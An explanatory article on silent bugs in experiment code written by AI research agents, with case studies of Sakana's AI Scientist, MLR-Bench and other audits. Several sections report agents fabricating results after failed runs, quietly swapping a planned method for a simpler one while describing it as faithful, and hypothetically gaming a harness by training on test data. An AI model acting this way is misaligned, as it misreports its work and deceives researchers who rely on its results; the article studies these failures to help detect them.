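# Silent bugs in experiment code written by AI research agents

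## What a silent bug in an experiment is

A silent bug is a fault in code that raises no error and yields a plausible but wrong result. Silent bugs can occur in any software, but they are especially troublesome in machine learning, where an experiment usually produces one figure, such as an accuracy or a loss, that nobody could have calculated beforehand.

Research agents write more and more of the code behind those figures. These are language models that use tools to plan, write and run experiments over many steps, with little human help. An agent starts from a question and writes the experiment code, meaning the code that loads data, trains or queries a model, applies the treatment and computes the reported numbers. It then runs the code, reads the output and often drafts the paper. A person may read only the paper, which may give no sign if the code computed something different from what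 the paper describes.

### From data to reported number

Suppose a small experiment tests whether augmentation, which here means randomly cropping the training pictures, makes an image classifier more accurate. The pictures fall into ten classes, and 100 of them are used for testing. The script loads the pictures and their labels, then trains a network by lowering a loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions fit the labels. Half of the runs use augmentation, which is the intervention, the change whose effect the experimenter wants to measure. The other runs differ only in not using augmentation and are the control condition. The script then measures accuracy on the test pictures, repeats the process with several random seeds (starting values for the random-number generator), and prints a mean and a spread for each condition.

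Python stops if a file is missing or if two arrays have incompatible shapes, but it cannot check that a label belongs to its picture. Any bug that leaves shapes and types intact therefore raises no error, and such bugs can occur at every stage of the experiment.

Labels can slip by one position when data is loaded. The clearest case is in language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word, a piece of a word or a single character) from the tokens before it, so their labels are the same text shifted by one place. Calvin University's teaching notebook *Models for Sequence Data* does this with a sentence about a quick brown fox. The inputs are all the characters but the last and the targets are all but the first, so that "T" should lead to "h" and "h" to "e". The notebook then asserts that the two arrays have the same shape. Without the shift, that assertion would still hold, but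 the target at each position would be the character the model had just received. The model would learn to copy its input, and the loss would fall towards zero, far below anything possible on real text, where the next word is never quite certain. Someone who didn't know this could mistake the low loss for a successful run. Shifting twice is also a bug. Some libraries shift the labels inside the model, and a script that also shifts them will train the model to predict two places ahead, with a loss that looks ordinary.

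A training script can silently use the wrong loss. In a ten-class classifier, the last layer produces ten raw scores, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the right class. The cross-entropy function in PyTorch, a deep-learning library, applies softmax itself, so a network that already ends in a softmax gets it twice. Suppose the network is perfect and puts 1 on the right class and 0 on the other nine. The second softmax turns that 1 into e/(e + 9), about 0.23, so the lowest possible loss is ln(1 + 9/e), about 1.46. A network that puts all its probability on a wrong class gets ln(e + 9), about 2.46, which is only 1 higher. The network still learns to some extent, and accuracy rises, because softmax preserves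 the order of the scores. But a confident mistake now adds little to the loss, and the correction passed back through the inner softmax shrinks almost to nothing when the network puts nearly all its probability on one class, right or wrong. Two methods compared under this loss may well rank differently under the intended one.

A silent bug can prevent the intervention from being applied at all. For example, a script might accept an option for augmentation, store it and copy it into the log, but never use it. Treated and control runs then train on the same pictures, so any difference between them is chance, yet the log shows augmentation as "on" for every treated run. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar, real bug in Keras, the high-level interface of Google's TensorFlow library. A user gave the optimiser, the routine that adjusts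 a model's weights, its learning rate as a variable, and later set that variable to 0. The weight should have stopped changing, but it went from 0.90 to 0.80 to 0.70 and onwards, while the script printed a learning rate of 0.0 beside each new value.

The script then measures the network's accuracy on the 100 test pictures, scoring them in batches of 64 and 36 to save memory. The network gets 48 right in the larger batch and 9 in the smaller, for accuracies of 0.75 and 0.25. If the script averages the two, it reports 0.50, but the true accuracy is 57 out of 100, or 0.57. Worse, the error depends on the batch size, so the same network gains seven points if all 100 pictures are scored in one batch. Keras once had this bug. Given three examples in batches of two and one, with mean losses of 10 and 9, it reported a loss of 9.5 instead of 9.67. Tambon and colleagues rated the bug 2 on their four-point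 scale of harm, since the model trained and worked as before. That rating is fair for somebody who wants to use the model, but it seems too mild for an experiment, where the reported number is the product.

A silent bug can also affect results that are aggregated over several seeds. Suppose the script takes a seed from the command line, but a helper function resets the random-number generator to 0 before each run. Five seeds then give five copies of one run, and the spread across them, which the paper prints as its error bar, comes out close to zero and makes the finding look very robust. The copies can still differ slightly, because some operations on graphics chips add numbers in a varying order. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on checking the training of language models at Amazon, cites 2020 work by Pham and colleagues in which identical runs with fixed seeds differed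 by up to 2.9 points of accuracy. So five slightly different numbers do not prove that the seed had any effect. Random numbers can also be duplicated within a single run. *Dataloaders multiprocess with torch.manual_seed*, a thread on PyTorch's user forum, quotes a passage of the documentation that warned about worker processes starting with duplicate NumPy seeds and returning identical random numbers. In the picture experiment, several workers would then draw the same random crops.

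A reader who distrusts only results that look too good will question the near-zero loss, and perhaps the missing spread, but will miss the other three faults because their output looks normal.

### Bug, shortcut, fabrication, gaming

Bugs are only one cause of wrong numbers in papers. Suppose an agent's paper reports that random cropping raised accuracy from 0.55 to 0.57 over five seeds, and the claim is false.

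If no line of the code read the cropping option, and nothing in the agent's records suggests that it noticed, the problem is a bug. If the cropping code kept crashing, and the agent substituted a simple left-right flip, noted the simplification in a comment, and then wrote a paper about cropping, the problem is an unreported shortcut. The code does what the agent wrote it to do, but the paper's description is false. If the runs hit their time limit and the agent typed plausible figures into the table, the result is a fabrication, because no computation produced those figures. If the agent trained the network on the test pictures because its harness (the software that gives an agent tasks and tools and scores its output) rewards test accuracy, the problem is deliberate gaming. A real computation produced the number, but it no longer measures what the score was meant to measure.

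Rerunning the code exposes most fabrications, because the reported figures do not reappear. It cannot distinguish a bug from a shortcut, since both reproduce the reported figures and both show up as a mismatch between code and paper. Telling them apart requires reading the trace log, the record of everything the agent wrote, ran and saw during the project. Even the log is not conclusive, because the text a language model writes as it works is not a complete account of what led to its actions. "The agent knew" is therefore best taken to mean only that the log explicitly mentions the substitution. A bug becomes an unreported shortcut once the agent has read a warning about the bug, remarked on it, and left it out of the paper.

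The labels matter because the remedies differ. A good test can expose an option that the code never reads, but it helps much less if the agent also makes up the test's output. Data leakage, weak baselines and results from a single seed are another kind of error, in which the code may do what its author intended but the results still don't support the conclusion.

### Why no general test exists

In software testing, an oracle is whatever determines whether an output is right. A crash acts as its own oracle because it shows that something went wrong. Recognizing a silent bug requires someone to know the right answer, and people run experiments when they don't know it. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026), a paper on a library of checks for PyTorch models, describes the code under test as a numerical program whose correct output is unknown.

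A more basic problem than the missing answer key is that each of the five faults above would be reasonable code for some other purpose. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, needs labels equal to its inputs. An unweighted average of accuracies makes sense when the groups are hospitals and small ones should count as much as large ones. Running five times from one seed tests whether a result reproduces exactly. An option that no line reads may be a harmless leftover from an earlier version. The doubled softmax limits the loss from any single mistake, which might be useful when labels are unreliable. These lines are wrong only because they don't do what the experimenter intended, and that intention is usually written in prose, in a plan or a paper, where no program can compare it with the code.

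Misunderstood intentions are also a known source of bugs in AI-generated code. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir et al., 2026) reviews 126 studies and finds that functional bugs are one of the two kinds reported most often. It also describes a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers who use language models for coding. They had little trouble with syntax errors, but they found misunderstandings of the request and unconfirmed assumptions hard to diagnose, and the misunderstandings harder to fix than other bugs. The sample was small and made up of programmers in general rather than experimenters, but the result is what one would expect if tests cannot check whether code does what the user intended.

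Silent bugs are hard to detect even in library functions, which come with documentation. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) sorts silent bugs in these libraries into nine types. It identifies a full general oracle, or way to tell whether an output is correct, for only one type, wrong gradients, which a tester can compare with a numerical estimate. Three more types have a partial oracle. The common one runs the same function on a CPU and a GPU and compares the outputs, so it misses logic errors that occur on both. Zhang and colleagues had a language model turn old bug reports into new test cases, each with its own custom oracle, and found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch. The CPU-GPU comparison could not detect 96% of them, and 74% had existed for more than three years.

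A trusted second implementation can serve as an oracle, where one exists. Wen and colleagues compare each part of a training run with a reference that the code under test did not produce. They had no independent implementation of the layers in one new model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so their check could not determine whether those layers were correct. New research methods nearly always lack an independent implementation too. Code can also be checked against known properties. An untrained classifier with C classes should have a cross-entropy near ln C, which is 2.30 for ten classes, and Gwardys's library warns if it doesn't. A classifier with the doubled softmax also starts at 2.30, so this check doesn't catch that bug.

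### Silent bugs before research agents

Silent bugs predate AI research agents. Karpathy wrote in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019) that a misconfigured network raises an error only if the practitioner is lucky: "Most of the time it will train but silently work a bit worse."

Two years later, Tambon and colleagues looked for silent bugs in 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras from TensorFlow's public issue tracker. Three of them reviewed the reports independently and kept a case if the bug was real and reproducible, the developers had fixed it, and it did not stop the program. That left 77 bugs, which they sorted by effect.

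| Kind | Share of the 77 | A case |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 29.9% | The unweighted average over batches |
| Wrong parameter setting | 20.8% | The learning rate of 0 that had no effect |
| Wrong displayed message | 19.5% | A progress bar that floods the screen |
| Wrong save or reload | 13% | Accuracy of 100% before saving, 50% after reloading |
| Wrong shape | 7.8% | A custom layer with a misreported output shape |
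| Performance degradation | 5.2% | Repeated evaluation calls that slow down and fill the memory |
| Wrong structure | 3.9% | Duplicate layers in the finished model |

The study's definition is wider than an experimenter needs, because it includes bugs that only flood the screen or slow down a call, and these do not falsify a result. Wrong calculations do, and 13 of those received the highest grade of harm because their outcomes were completely different from the expected ones. The rate of 77 out of 1,168 is weak evidence of how common silent bugs are, since a bug was counted only if a user noticed it and it turned out to be in the library rather than in the user's own script. One of the 103 developers who answered the follow-up survey said of one kind of bug, "I may have not noticed it if the model converges anyway."

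Later studies of deep-learning libraries found larger shares, though of different totals. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Chen, Liang and others, which found that 24.3% of 1,000 fixed bugs in four frameworks gave incorrect results without a crash. In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied torch.compile, a tool that rewrites a PyTorch model into faster code. Of 296 reports that PyTorch's developers had marked as high priority in the year to April 2025, 19.2% concerned wrong outputs from torch.compile, almost as many as concerned its crashes. One such bug kept OLMo, an industrial language model, from converging in training. Li and colleagues also tried five existing testing tools on a benchmark of these bugs, and together the tools found 33.8%. Bugs like these affect scripts that contain no errors themselves, so a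 reviewer could read every line of an experiment and find nothing wrong.

The most detailed recent cases come from Wen and colleagues. In their system, a coding agent runs a fixed set of checks on newly released language models, and a human reviewer confirms each problem. They found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models in September and October 2026, and 32 of these were silent. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that followed their recipe and trained stably to the end. When one framework loaded gpt-oss-20b, it swapped the rows and columns of a weight matrix in each of 32 sub-networks. The matrices were square, so their shapes still fitted, and the loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48 but then fell as a loss should. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the training code left the token that ends a reply out of the loss, so the model wasn't trained when to stop. In another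 case, a 16-bit number format was too coarse for the small updates of a low learning rate. The loss looked normal, but 92% of the sampled weights that a training step should have changed kept their old value. *TTrace* (2025), which covers training spread across many chips, also warns that a faulty program can produce loss and gradient curves much like those of a correct one.

The Amazon team was evaluating its own system and chose brand-new models, which are likely to have more faults, so its count of 61 can't be used to estimate how common such faults are. It still shows that a falling loss is not evidence of correct code.

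Relatively few silent bugs seem to be in the model itself. Gwardys's library inspects a model and a single batch of data before training starts. Such a tester could have detected only 3 of 28 real PyTorch bugs from the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow, and only 3 of 18 silent training errors published by the makers of TrainCheck, another checking tool. Most of those 18 errors arose in distributed training, compilers and frameworks. The Stack Overflow bugs are closer to what a research agent produces, because they come from people's own scripts, with the data handling and training loops that an agent writes anew for each experiment.

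## The first independent test of Sakana's AI Scientist

In 2024, the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI released the AI Scientist, an early research agent that it said could take a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper for about $15. The agent attracted a lot of praise, much of it from people who hadn't run it. In February 2025, Beel, Kan and Baumgart published *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, reporting what they believed to be the first thorough test by outsiders. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, so their results are now out of date. Auditors examined much stronger agents in 2026.

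### Five passes over a template

The AI Scientist needed a template from the user, mainly a working Python script that trains and tests a model, a second script that draws the plots, a description of the research direction, and some seed ideas. Baumgart, then a third-year bachelor's student at the University of Siegen, spent about 15 hours writing one. His script trained FunkSVD, a simple recommender algorithm, on MovieLens-100k, a standard set of film ratings. It measured the root mean squared error (RMSE) of the predicted ratings, where lower is better. The research direction was recommender systems that use less energy.

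The system added ten ideas of its own to the two seed ideas. For each of the twelve, it gave the script to Aider, a coding assistant that also runs on a language model, which could revise the script up to five times. The template had 6,260 characters. Across the seven ideas that ran, the first pass added an average of 529 characters, or about 8%, and the later passes added 118, 83, 66 and 21. In four of the seven, the script's length changed by no more than four characters after the first pass. This would be expected if Aider mostly reacted to error messages, since it would have nothing to fix once a script ran without errors, but the test did not examine the reason.

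The experiments for five of the twelve ideas never ran because Aider kept cycling through faulty versions of the same code. These failures did little harm, since code that crashes produces no results to report. The other seven ideas became manuscripts.

### The e-fold case

One of the seed ideas was e-fold cross-validation, a method that Beel and Baumgart had helped develop. It is a variant of k-fold cross-validation, a common way to estimate how well a model will do on new data. The k-fold method splits the data into k parts, trains the model k times, each time leaving out a different part and testing on it, and averages the k errors. Each round of training takes time and energy, so the e-fold method is meant to use a smaller number of folds, e, while keeping the estimate reliable.

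The AI Scientist planned to test e at 2, 3, 4 and 5, but its code left e at 2 throughout. The system also failed to re-run the k-fold baseline, and the comparison then made e-fold look better than k-fold. Beel and colleagues call this outcome impossible because, by design, e-fold can only save energy.

Even without reading the code, a reader can tell that something was wrong. Using fewer folds only changes how many times the recommender is tested, so it can't make the recommender better. Suppose five folds give errors of 0.92, 0.93, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.94, for an average of 0.94. Stopping after two gives 0.925, but the algorithm is the same, and the gap of 0.015 comes from which parts of the data happened to be tested first. At best, e-fold can give the same error with less computation. If a paper reports a lower error as a benefit of the method, the difference came either from chance or from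 something else that differed between the runs. The k-fold number is the next thing to check, because nobody re-ran that baseline.

The stuck parameter would have shown up in the running times, which an experiment about saving energy ought to examine anyway. Training takes five rounds when e is 5 and two when e is 2, so the longest run should take about two and a half times as long as the shortest. Four runs of equal length would mean that e had not changed.

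Neither argument requires knowing the correct RMSE, which nobody knew, but both require knowing what e-fold cross-validation is for, as the evaluators did. A reader unfamiliar with the method could easily have accepted the reported improvement. Nothing in the published account suggests that the system noticed the stuck parameter, so it counts as a bug rather than a shortcut. The missing baseline was a control condition, and its absence would have spoiled the comparison even if e had varied as planned.

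A similar problem affected another manuscript, which claimed to present an energy-efficient algorithm. Training time fell from 116 seconds to 115, the RMSE improved, and memory use rose. The paper did not address whether the one-second difference was noise, or why a change meant to save energy would make predictions more accurate.

Four of the seven manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers, including hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) that did not match the experiment. Beel and colleagues do not separate the wrong numbers from the invented ones, and a paper can also contain a wrong number because the system miscopied it from a correct script. The number of silent bugs could therefore be higher or lower than four. The sample is also very small, with one template, one dataset and one research area.

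### A reviewer that rejected nearly everything

The AI Scientist came with an automated reviewer, which Sakana said worked "with near-human accuracy". The reviewer extracts the text from a PDF and returns a summary, a list of strengths and weaknesses, scores, and a recommendation to accept or reject. It cannot interpret figures or tables.

The AI Scientist's automated reviewer recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts, which seems right, but its reasons were less impressive. It complained about weak theoretical justification, possible biases and the use of a single small dataset. The dataset criticism was fair, but Baumgart had chosen the dataset, not the system. According to Beel and colleagues, the reviewer found none of the truly serious faults. It overlooked flawed experimental results and missing sections, including a placeholder in one manuscript that read "Conclusions Here".

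They also gave it ten papers by human authors, five of which human reviewers had accepted. It rejected nine of the ten, including at least four of the accepted five. A rejection from a reviewer that rejects 16 of 17 papers provides almost no information, so its rejection of the seven manuscripts can't count as detecting their bugs.

Access to the code would have helped reveal the stuck parameter, which is hard to detect from a paper that describes four settings. Even without the code, a reader could question the claim that e-fold had beaten k-fold. A later controlled study examined how much reviewers miss when they see only the paper.

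The reviewer's weakness matters more because the manuscripts took so little money and work to produce. Together, the seven cost $42 in OpenAI fees, and each took about three and a half hours of human work. Beel and colleagues compared them to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate in a hurry, and thought such a student might still pass if the instructor didn't look closely at the code.

### What version 2 changed

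Two months after the Siegen test, *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) presented Sakana's successor system, which does not need a template. A managing agent takes each project through four stages: a working prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove one component at a time to see what it contributed.

Within each stage, the system builds a tree of scripts instead of revising a single one. A language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the published runs) writes a plan and a script, and the system runs the script. If the script crashes, the system labels it "buggy". If it finishes, a model that can read images inspects the plots, and the script is also labeled buggy if that model finds a problem such as a missing legend. The system tries to repair buggy scripts and builds on the others, and a language model picks the most promising of these by their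 metrics, training curves and plots. At the end of each stage, the system repeats the best experiments with different random seeds.

This addresses much of what went wrong in Siegen. A script that won't run is now one failed branch among several, and repeated runs would give some estimate of the noise in a one-second difference. But a script passes as non-buggy if it doesn't crash and its plots look fine, and the e-fold script could have met that standard. Repeating a script with new seeds also repeats its silent bugs. Choosing scripts partly by their metrics may make matters worse, because a script with a bug that inflates its score is more likely to be chosen.

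Yamada and colleagues tested the system by submitting three of its manuscripts to a workshop on negative results at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The organizers had agreed, and the reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which. People chose three ideas out of about forty, ran each several times, and picked the best manuscript for each, but did not edit code or text. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. The team estimates that workshops accept 60–80% of submissions, compared with 20–30% at the main conferences. The team also reviewed the code behind its papers and published its findings, including the faults.

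### A penalty on the wrong layer

The accepted paper asks whether a regularizer, an extra penalty added to the loss, helps a network to handle new combinations of familiar parts. The task is simple arithmetic, such as 3+4. The network is an LSTM, which reads an expression one character at a time and updates an internal memory, its hidden state, after each one. Writing h_t for the hidden state after character t, and T for the number of characters, the paper defines the penalty as

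L_comp = (1/(T − 1)) · Σ ‖h_{t+1} − h_t‖²

with the sum running from t = 1 to T − 1. It adds this to the ordinary loss, multiplied by a weight λ. The hypothesis is that a network whose hidden state changes gently will generalize better.

The code instead computes the penalty on the embeddings, which are the vectors that a lookup table assigns to each character before the LSTM processes the input. The hidden state does not appear in the penalty, and the vector for "+" is the same in every expression. For 3+4, the penalty is therefore proportional to the sum of two squared distances, one between the vectors for "3" and "+" and one between those for "+" and "4". This pulls the vectors for digits and operators towards each other, which if anything makes the characters harder to tell apart. Training can also lower the penalty without changing what the network computes, by shrinking all the vectors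 and enlarging the weights applied to them.

The paper's check of the regularizer would have succeeded whether or not the hidden state had changed, because it measured the penalty on the same embeddings. The paper reports that the penalty fell as λ rose, and concludes from this that the regularizer was working.

Yamada and colleagues found the mismatch when they inspected the code, but they treat it mainly as a problem of wording. They think the paper should have used the symbol e_t and called these vectors embeddings. This is partly reasonable, because the original idea was only about "internal representations", which could include embeddings. But the script stores the embeddings in a variable called `hidden_states`, which looks more like a mistake than a choice and may be why the paper describes the method as it does.

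Whichever it was, the reviewers assessed a method that the system had never run. One of them summarized the method as penalizing changes in the hidden state, and all three wanted a better explanation of why that should help. The negative result may be true of embeddings, but it provides no evidence about hidden states.

Another problem was that the script that generated the data never checked for duplicates, although the paper said that the 200 test expressions did not occur in the training set. The script drew two digits from 1 to 9 and an operator at random. Yamada and colleagues generated the data ten times with two operators and found that about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set.

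The real overlap between the test and training sets was probably much larger than 57%. Two operators allow only 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 different expressions, and the training set has 1,000 items. The chance that a given expression is missing from the training set is (161/162)^1000, or about 0.2%, so nearly every test item should also be in it. Counting each distinct test expression once (there are about 115 on average) and dividing by all 200 test items gives 57%. If the team calculated the overlap this way, the audit also contains a small silent bug.

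The test data therefore contained almost none of the new combinations that the regularizer was meant to help with. When the team used the numbers 10 to 19 instead, the ordinary LSTM's accuracy dropped from 85% to 0%. The accuracy of a version with attention, which lets the network look back over the whole expression, dropped from 100% to 56%. The paper had described the two versions as performing about equally well, although its own plot showed the version with attention far ahead.

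One of the rejected manuscripts has a different kind of fault. It studies how wrong labels affect calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and reports that a correction called temperature scaling brought a slight improvement. The code defines temperature scaling but never uses it. Yamada and colleagues think that the writing stage, which had access to the plans and the code, did not detect that the experiment had never been run. The reported improvement is therefore fabricated, even if it came about through confusion. The paper also says that training lasted 100 epochs, or passes through the data, but it actually lasted 20 or 30.

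In the same project, the system could sometimes catch its own mistakes. Its first data-loading code had no option for choosing between the two planned kinds of label noise, but the system noticed and added one. The team also found that its function for measuring calibration was correct, since the results matched those of an established library on hand-made test cases.

### Invented results after failed runs

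*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports in its abstract that coding agents frequently produce invalid results, "e.g., in 80% of the cases". The benchmark contains 201 research tasks taken from conference workshops, but the 80% comes from only ten of them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran the experiments using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Eight of the ten projects reported results based on synthetic or placeholder data.

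Most of these cases don't seem to be silent bugs. Chen and colleagues read the execution logs and found that the cases often began with a visible failure, such as a runtime error or a missing dependency. The agent then generated synthetic results in place of the missing ones, even when instructed not to fabricate anything. A language model judge identified the eight cases using the code and logs. Human reviewers, who relied mostly on the papers, found fewer, but they noticed some implausible numbers. One pointed out that random sampling should score close to 0.5, while the paper reported 0.65.

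Chen and colleagues also ran AI Scientist-v2 once on each of the ten tasks, using OpenAI's o4-mini, and compared it with their own agent, which used o4-mini for ideas and writing and Claude Code for the experiments. Two language models searched the papers for faked results and for methods that the papers described but the code did not implement, such as reinforcement learning. Human annotators then checked the evidence. Both faults appeared in more than half of the tasks for each agent, and in almost all the papers by AI Scientist-v2. An unimplemented method is more like the misplaced penalty than an invented number is, so these results suggest that the penalty was not an isolated case, at least for agents of that generation.

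The annotators worked from what the two models had flagged, so the counts may leave out faults that both models missed. Such models may also be unreliable when they score papers. A Gemini model rated the soundness of AI Scientist-v2's papers at an average of 5.0 out of 10 and the other agent's at 2.0, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated them at 2.4 and 5.6.

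## Methods quietly replaced by simpler ones

An agent's paper can describe a method that its code lacks even if the agent set out to implement it. The first script may follow the plan, but then something fails, and each repair simplifies the code a little until a simpler, more familiar method has replaced the specified one. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) calls this implementation drift.

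Trehan and Chopra, of the AI lab Lossfunk, tested how far language models could take a research idea with little scaffolding. They built six agents on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to propose ideas, plan experiments, evaluate the output and outline papers. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, wrote the experiment code and ran it on Modal, a cloud computing service. Four ideas reached the coding stage, and three of them failed there or during evaluation.

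### A tree search that became an actor-critic

One of the failed projects aimed to improve differentiable tree search, a planner that searches a branching tree of possible actions using a world model, which is a network that learns to predict what an environment will do next. Every step of the search is a smooth calculation, so training can send corrections back through the whole tree to the world model. The existing version assumes that each action has one certain outcome. The project would instead use a world model that predicts probabilities and train it together with the planner. On slippery ice, such a planner should learn to stay away from a pit even if the path beside it is shorter.

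Claude Code's first two bugs caused visible errors. It updated the model's internal state incorrectly, so the matrix dimensions didn't match. It also wrote a planner that took one state at a time and a training loop that passed it a whole batch, which raised an index error. The next problem was speed. Planning for a batch multiplied the work by the batch size, and the run completed less than 1% of its training steps in an hour. The plan also set a search depth of 50,000, which was infeasible on one GPU in six hours, and Modal's time limits kept ending the runs early.

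The agent treated the slowness as one more error to fix and rewrote the training script around an actor-critic, a standard method in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how good the situation is. It could have reduced the depth, rewritten the planner to handle a batch at once, or reported that the experiment did not fit the budget. The new script did not search a tree, but it kept the file name `train_s_dts.py`, in which "dts" stands for differentiable tree search. Claude Code wrote in its notes that the rewrite preserved the core idea of joint optimization. The rewrite did keep some joint training, but the project was about training a tree search jointly with a world model.

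The Gemini agent that evaluated the output noticed the change. It called the method's name a "misnomer" and asked for the change to be documented, but it also described the rewrite as pragmatic and technically sound. The rewrite may well have been sound as software. Claude Code had described its "new strategy" in its records, which probably made the change easier to find.

The results alone would not have revealed that the code never searched a tree. The test was FrozenLake, a small game of crossing a grid of ice without falling into a hole, and both the new method and the baseline had a catastrophe rate of 0.0 on the single seed. A paper could have reported from these results that tree search made planning no safer. Even a faithful implementation could not have lowered the catastrophe rate, because the baseline's was already zero.

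### Dummy rewards and a cut gradient

Another failed project had bugs that were harder to see. Dreamer, a well-known agent with a world model, learns partly by reconstructing the pixels of its observations. The planned intervention was a perceptual loss that would compare the reconstruction with the original using the representations of CLIP, a network that relates pictures to text, so that the world model would keep what matters for meaning and drop visual detail.

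The prompt mentioned modern machine-learning practices, and the system therefore rewrote Dreamer, originally a TensorFlow program, in PyTorch. Some of the resulting errors were obvious. A layer that should have produced pictures of 64 × 64 pixels produced 31 × 31, and after a repair 79 × 79. Two others were silent:

- The code passed zeros as rewards instead of the real rewards from the task, which was to control a pole on a moving cart. The critic, the part that learns to predict reward, had nothing to learn, while the rest of the model went on training on the pictures.
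- The code called `.detach()` while processing pictures with CLIP. In PyTorch, this function returns the same numbers but cuts the path along which training sends corrections back. The script could still compute and print the perceptual loss, but the loss no longer had any effect on the decoder, the part that draws the reconstruction.

Because the loss was detached, it had no effect on training in the treated runs. The mistake is easy to make because CLIP's own weights must stay fixed, and detaching its output looks like a way to do that. But gradients must still pass through CLIP to reach the decoder. It is unknown whether Claude Code reasoned this way.

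The design was also flawed, because it had Dreamer learn from a fixed set of frames recorded during random play, when Dreamer needs to collect new experience as it improves. With these faults, the baseline performed 95% below established benchmarks, but the agent went on to test the hypothesis anyway. Suppose the published score is 800, so this baseline scores 40. A variant that scores 44 is 10% better, but neither version can do the task, so the difference is not evidence about perceptual losses. A published baseline is one of the few results in an experiment whose rough value is known in advance, so ignoring a gap this large wastes the best available test of the code. The evaluating agent caught the problem afterwards. It rated implementation fidelity, or how closely the code follows the plan, as "Low" and called for a complete reimplementation.

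### Defaults, forgotten settings and summary files

Trehan and Chopra trace many of the faults to habits from training data. In a project on Hanabi, a cooperative card game, the model kept installing an unmaintained version of the game's library. It also attributed later, unrelated errors to the library and switched back to the outdated version. A wrong library usually causes a crash eventually, but the same habit can be silent when it affects data. HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing chatbots, stores the background of some requests in a separate context field. The code at first loaded only the standard fields, leaving out the context. Without it, a request to explain "the process described above" becomes a different test item, but the script would still run without an error.

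In long sessions, Claude Code made up new hyperparameters for the baselines instead of looking up the planned ones. A baseline with a different learning rate is no longer a proper control. Claude Code also misremembered functions it had written earlier, so it calculated metrics inconsistently.

The agents that judged results and outlined papers tended to read Claude Code's summary files instead of the raw logs, so they adopted its optimistic view of the results. A shorter online version of *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* mentions a mean absolute error of exactly 0 and dummy reward signals that the models described as "successful hypothesis validation". An error of exactly 0 should have prompted someone to ask whether the code had compared a quantity with itself.

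This is hard to reconcile with the two cases in which the evaluating agent did catch the drift. Trehan and Chopra didn't count catches and misses, and they say their observations can't show how common any of these failures is. Their study covered four ideas and had no controlled comparisons. Their remedies, such as a fixed configuration file and a separate round of tests before the code runs, are therefore plausible but unproven.

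### The project that passed review

The fourth project used no training, which Trehan and Chopra think is why it survived. It tested whether semantic entropy could detect jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into answering a harmful request. The method samples several answers to one prompt, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they are spread. A jailbreak was expected to produce a mixture of refusals and compliance, but the detector missed 85–98% of the harmful prompts, largely because well-trained chatbots refuse in much the same words every time. The system then switched to studying why the method fails.

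The resulting paper was submitted to Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors. According to the organizers' paper, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025), three language models reviewed each of 253 complete submissions, a human expert also assessed the 79 highest-scoring ones, and the committee accepted 48. The Lossfunk paper got three scores of 4 (borderline accept) and one of 6. It also passed the conference's code audit, though Trehan and Chopra do not say what the auditors checked.

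The acceptance is weak evidence that the pipeline can find its own faults, because a person had to point out degenerate outputs during the evaluation and people toned down the claims in the draft. The paper is, however, a good example of disclosing a simpler method. The original version of semantic entropy groups answers by testing whether each implies the other, whereas this project grouped them by the similarity of their embeddings. The abstract mentions the change and limits the conclusion to "this SE variant". Only because of this disclosure could two of the three AI reviewers list the variant as a weakness.

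### Turning a paper into a contract

Trehan and Chopra relied on an evaluating agent to notice drift. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to make drift checkable by writing down in advance what the code must contain. Their framework, ABE-Ralph, has an agent reproduce a published paper under a contract, which is a machine-readable text file. The contract has three kinds of constraint. Structural constraints name the components the code needs, such as a particular kind of layer. Procedural constraints fix the data and the training, for example by setting a minimum number of training examples. Evaluative constraints name the metrics and the claims to be tested.

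The printed example contract is for dense passage retrieval (DPR), which finds passages relevant to a question by comparing learned vectors. It names two datasets and a baseline, BM25, which matches words. The expected result is a correct passage among DPR's top 20 for about 78% of questions. DPR must beat BM25 on every main metric, and the time limit is 18 hours on a laptop graphics card. GPT-4.1 generated the contract, so if it misread the paper, the error would carry over into the audit.

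The agent then works through eight steps, including looking for the real datasets, finding reference code, drafting a blueprint, trying the pipeline on five to ten samples, running the experiment and writing a report. The contract also limits how the agent can respond to a failure. For example, if the graphics card runs out of memory, the agent is not allowed to shrink the images from 256 × 256 to 64 × 64 pixels. It can instead split each batch into smaller pieces and add up their gradients before updating the weights, which saves memory without changing the data.

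Three checks follow. The numerical check compares the method's score m and the baseline's score b with the published values m\* and b\*, and passes the run if

sign(m − b) = sign(m\* − b\*) and |m − m\*| / |m\*| ≤ ε.

The DPR contract allows a relative tolerance of 0.05, so for a published value of 0.78, any score from 0.741 to 0.819 would pass the first check, provided that DPR also beats BM25. In the second check, a language model judges whether the experiment supports the paper's claims. The third check compares the structure of the code with that of the reference method.

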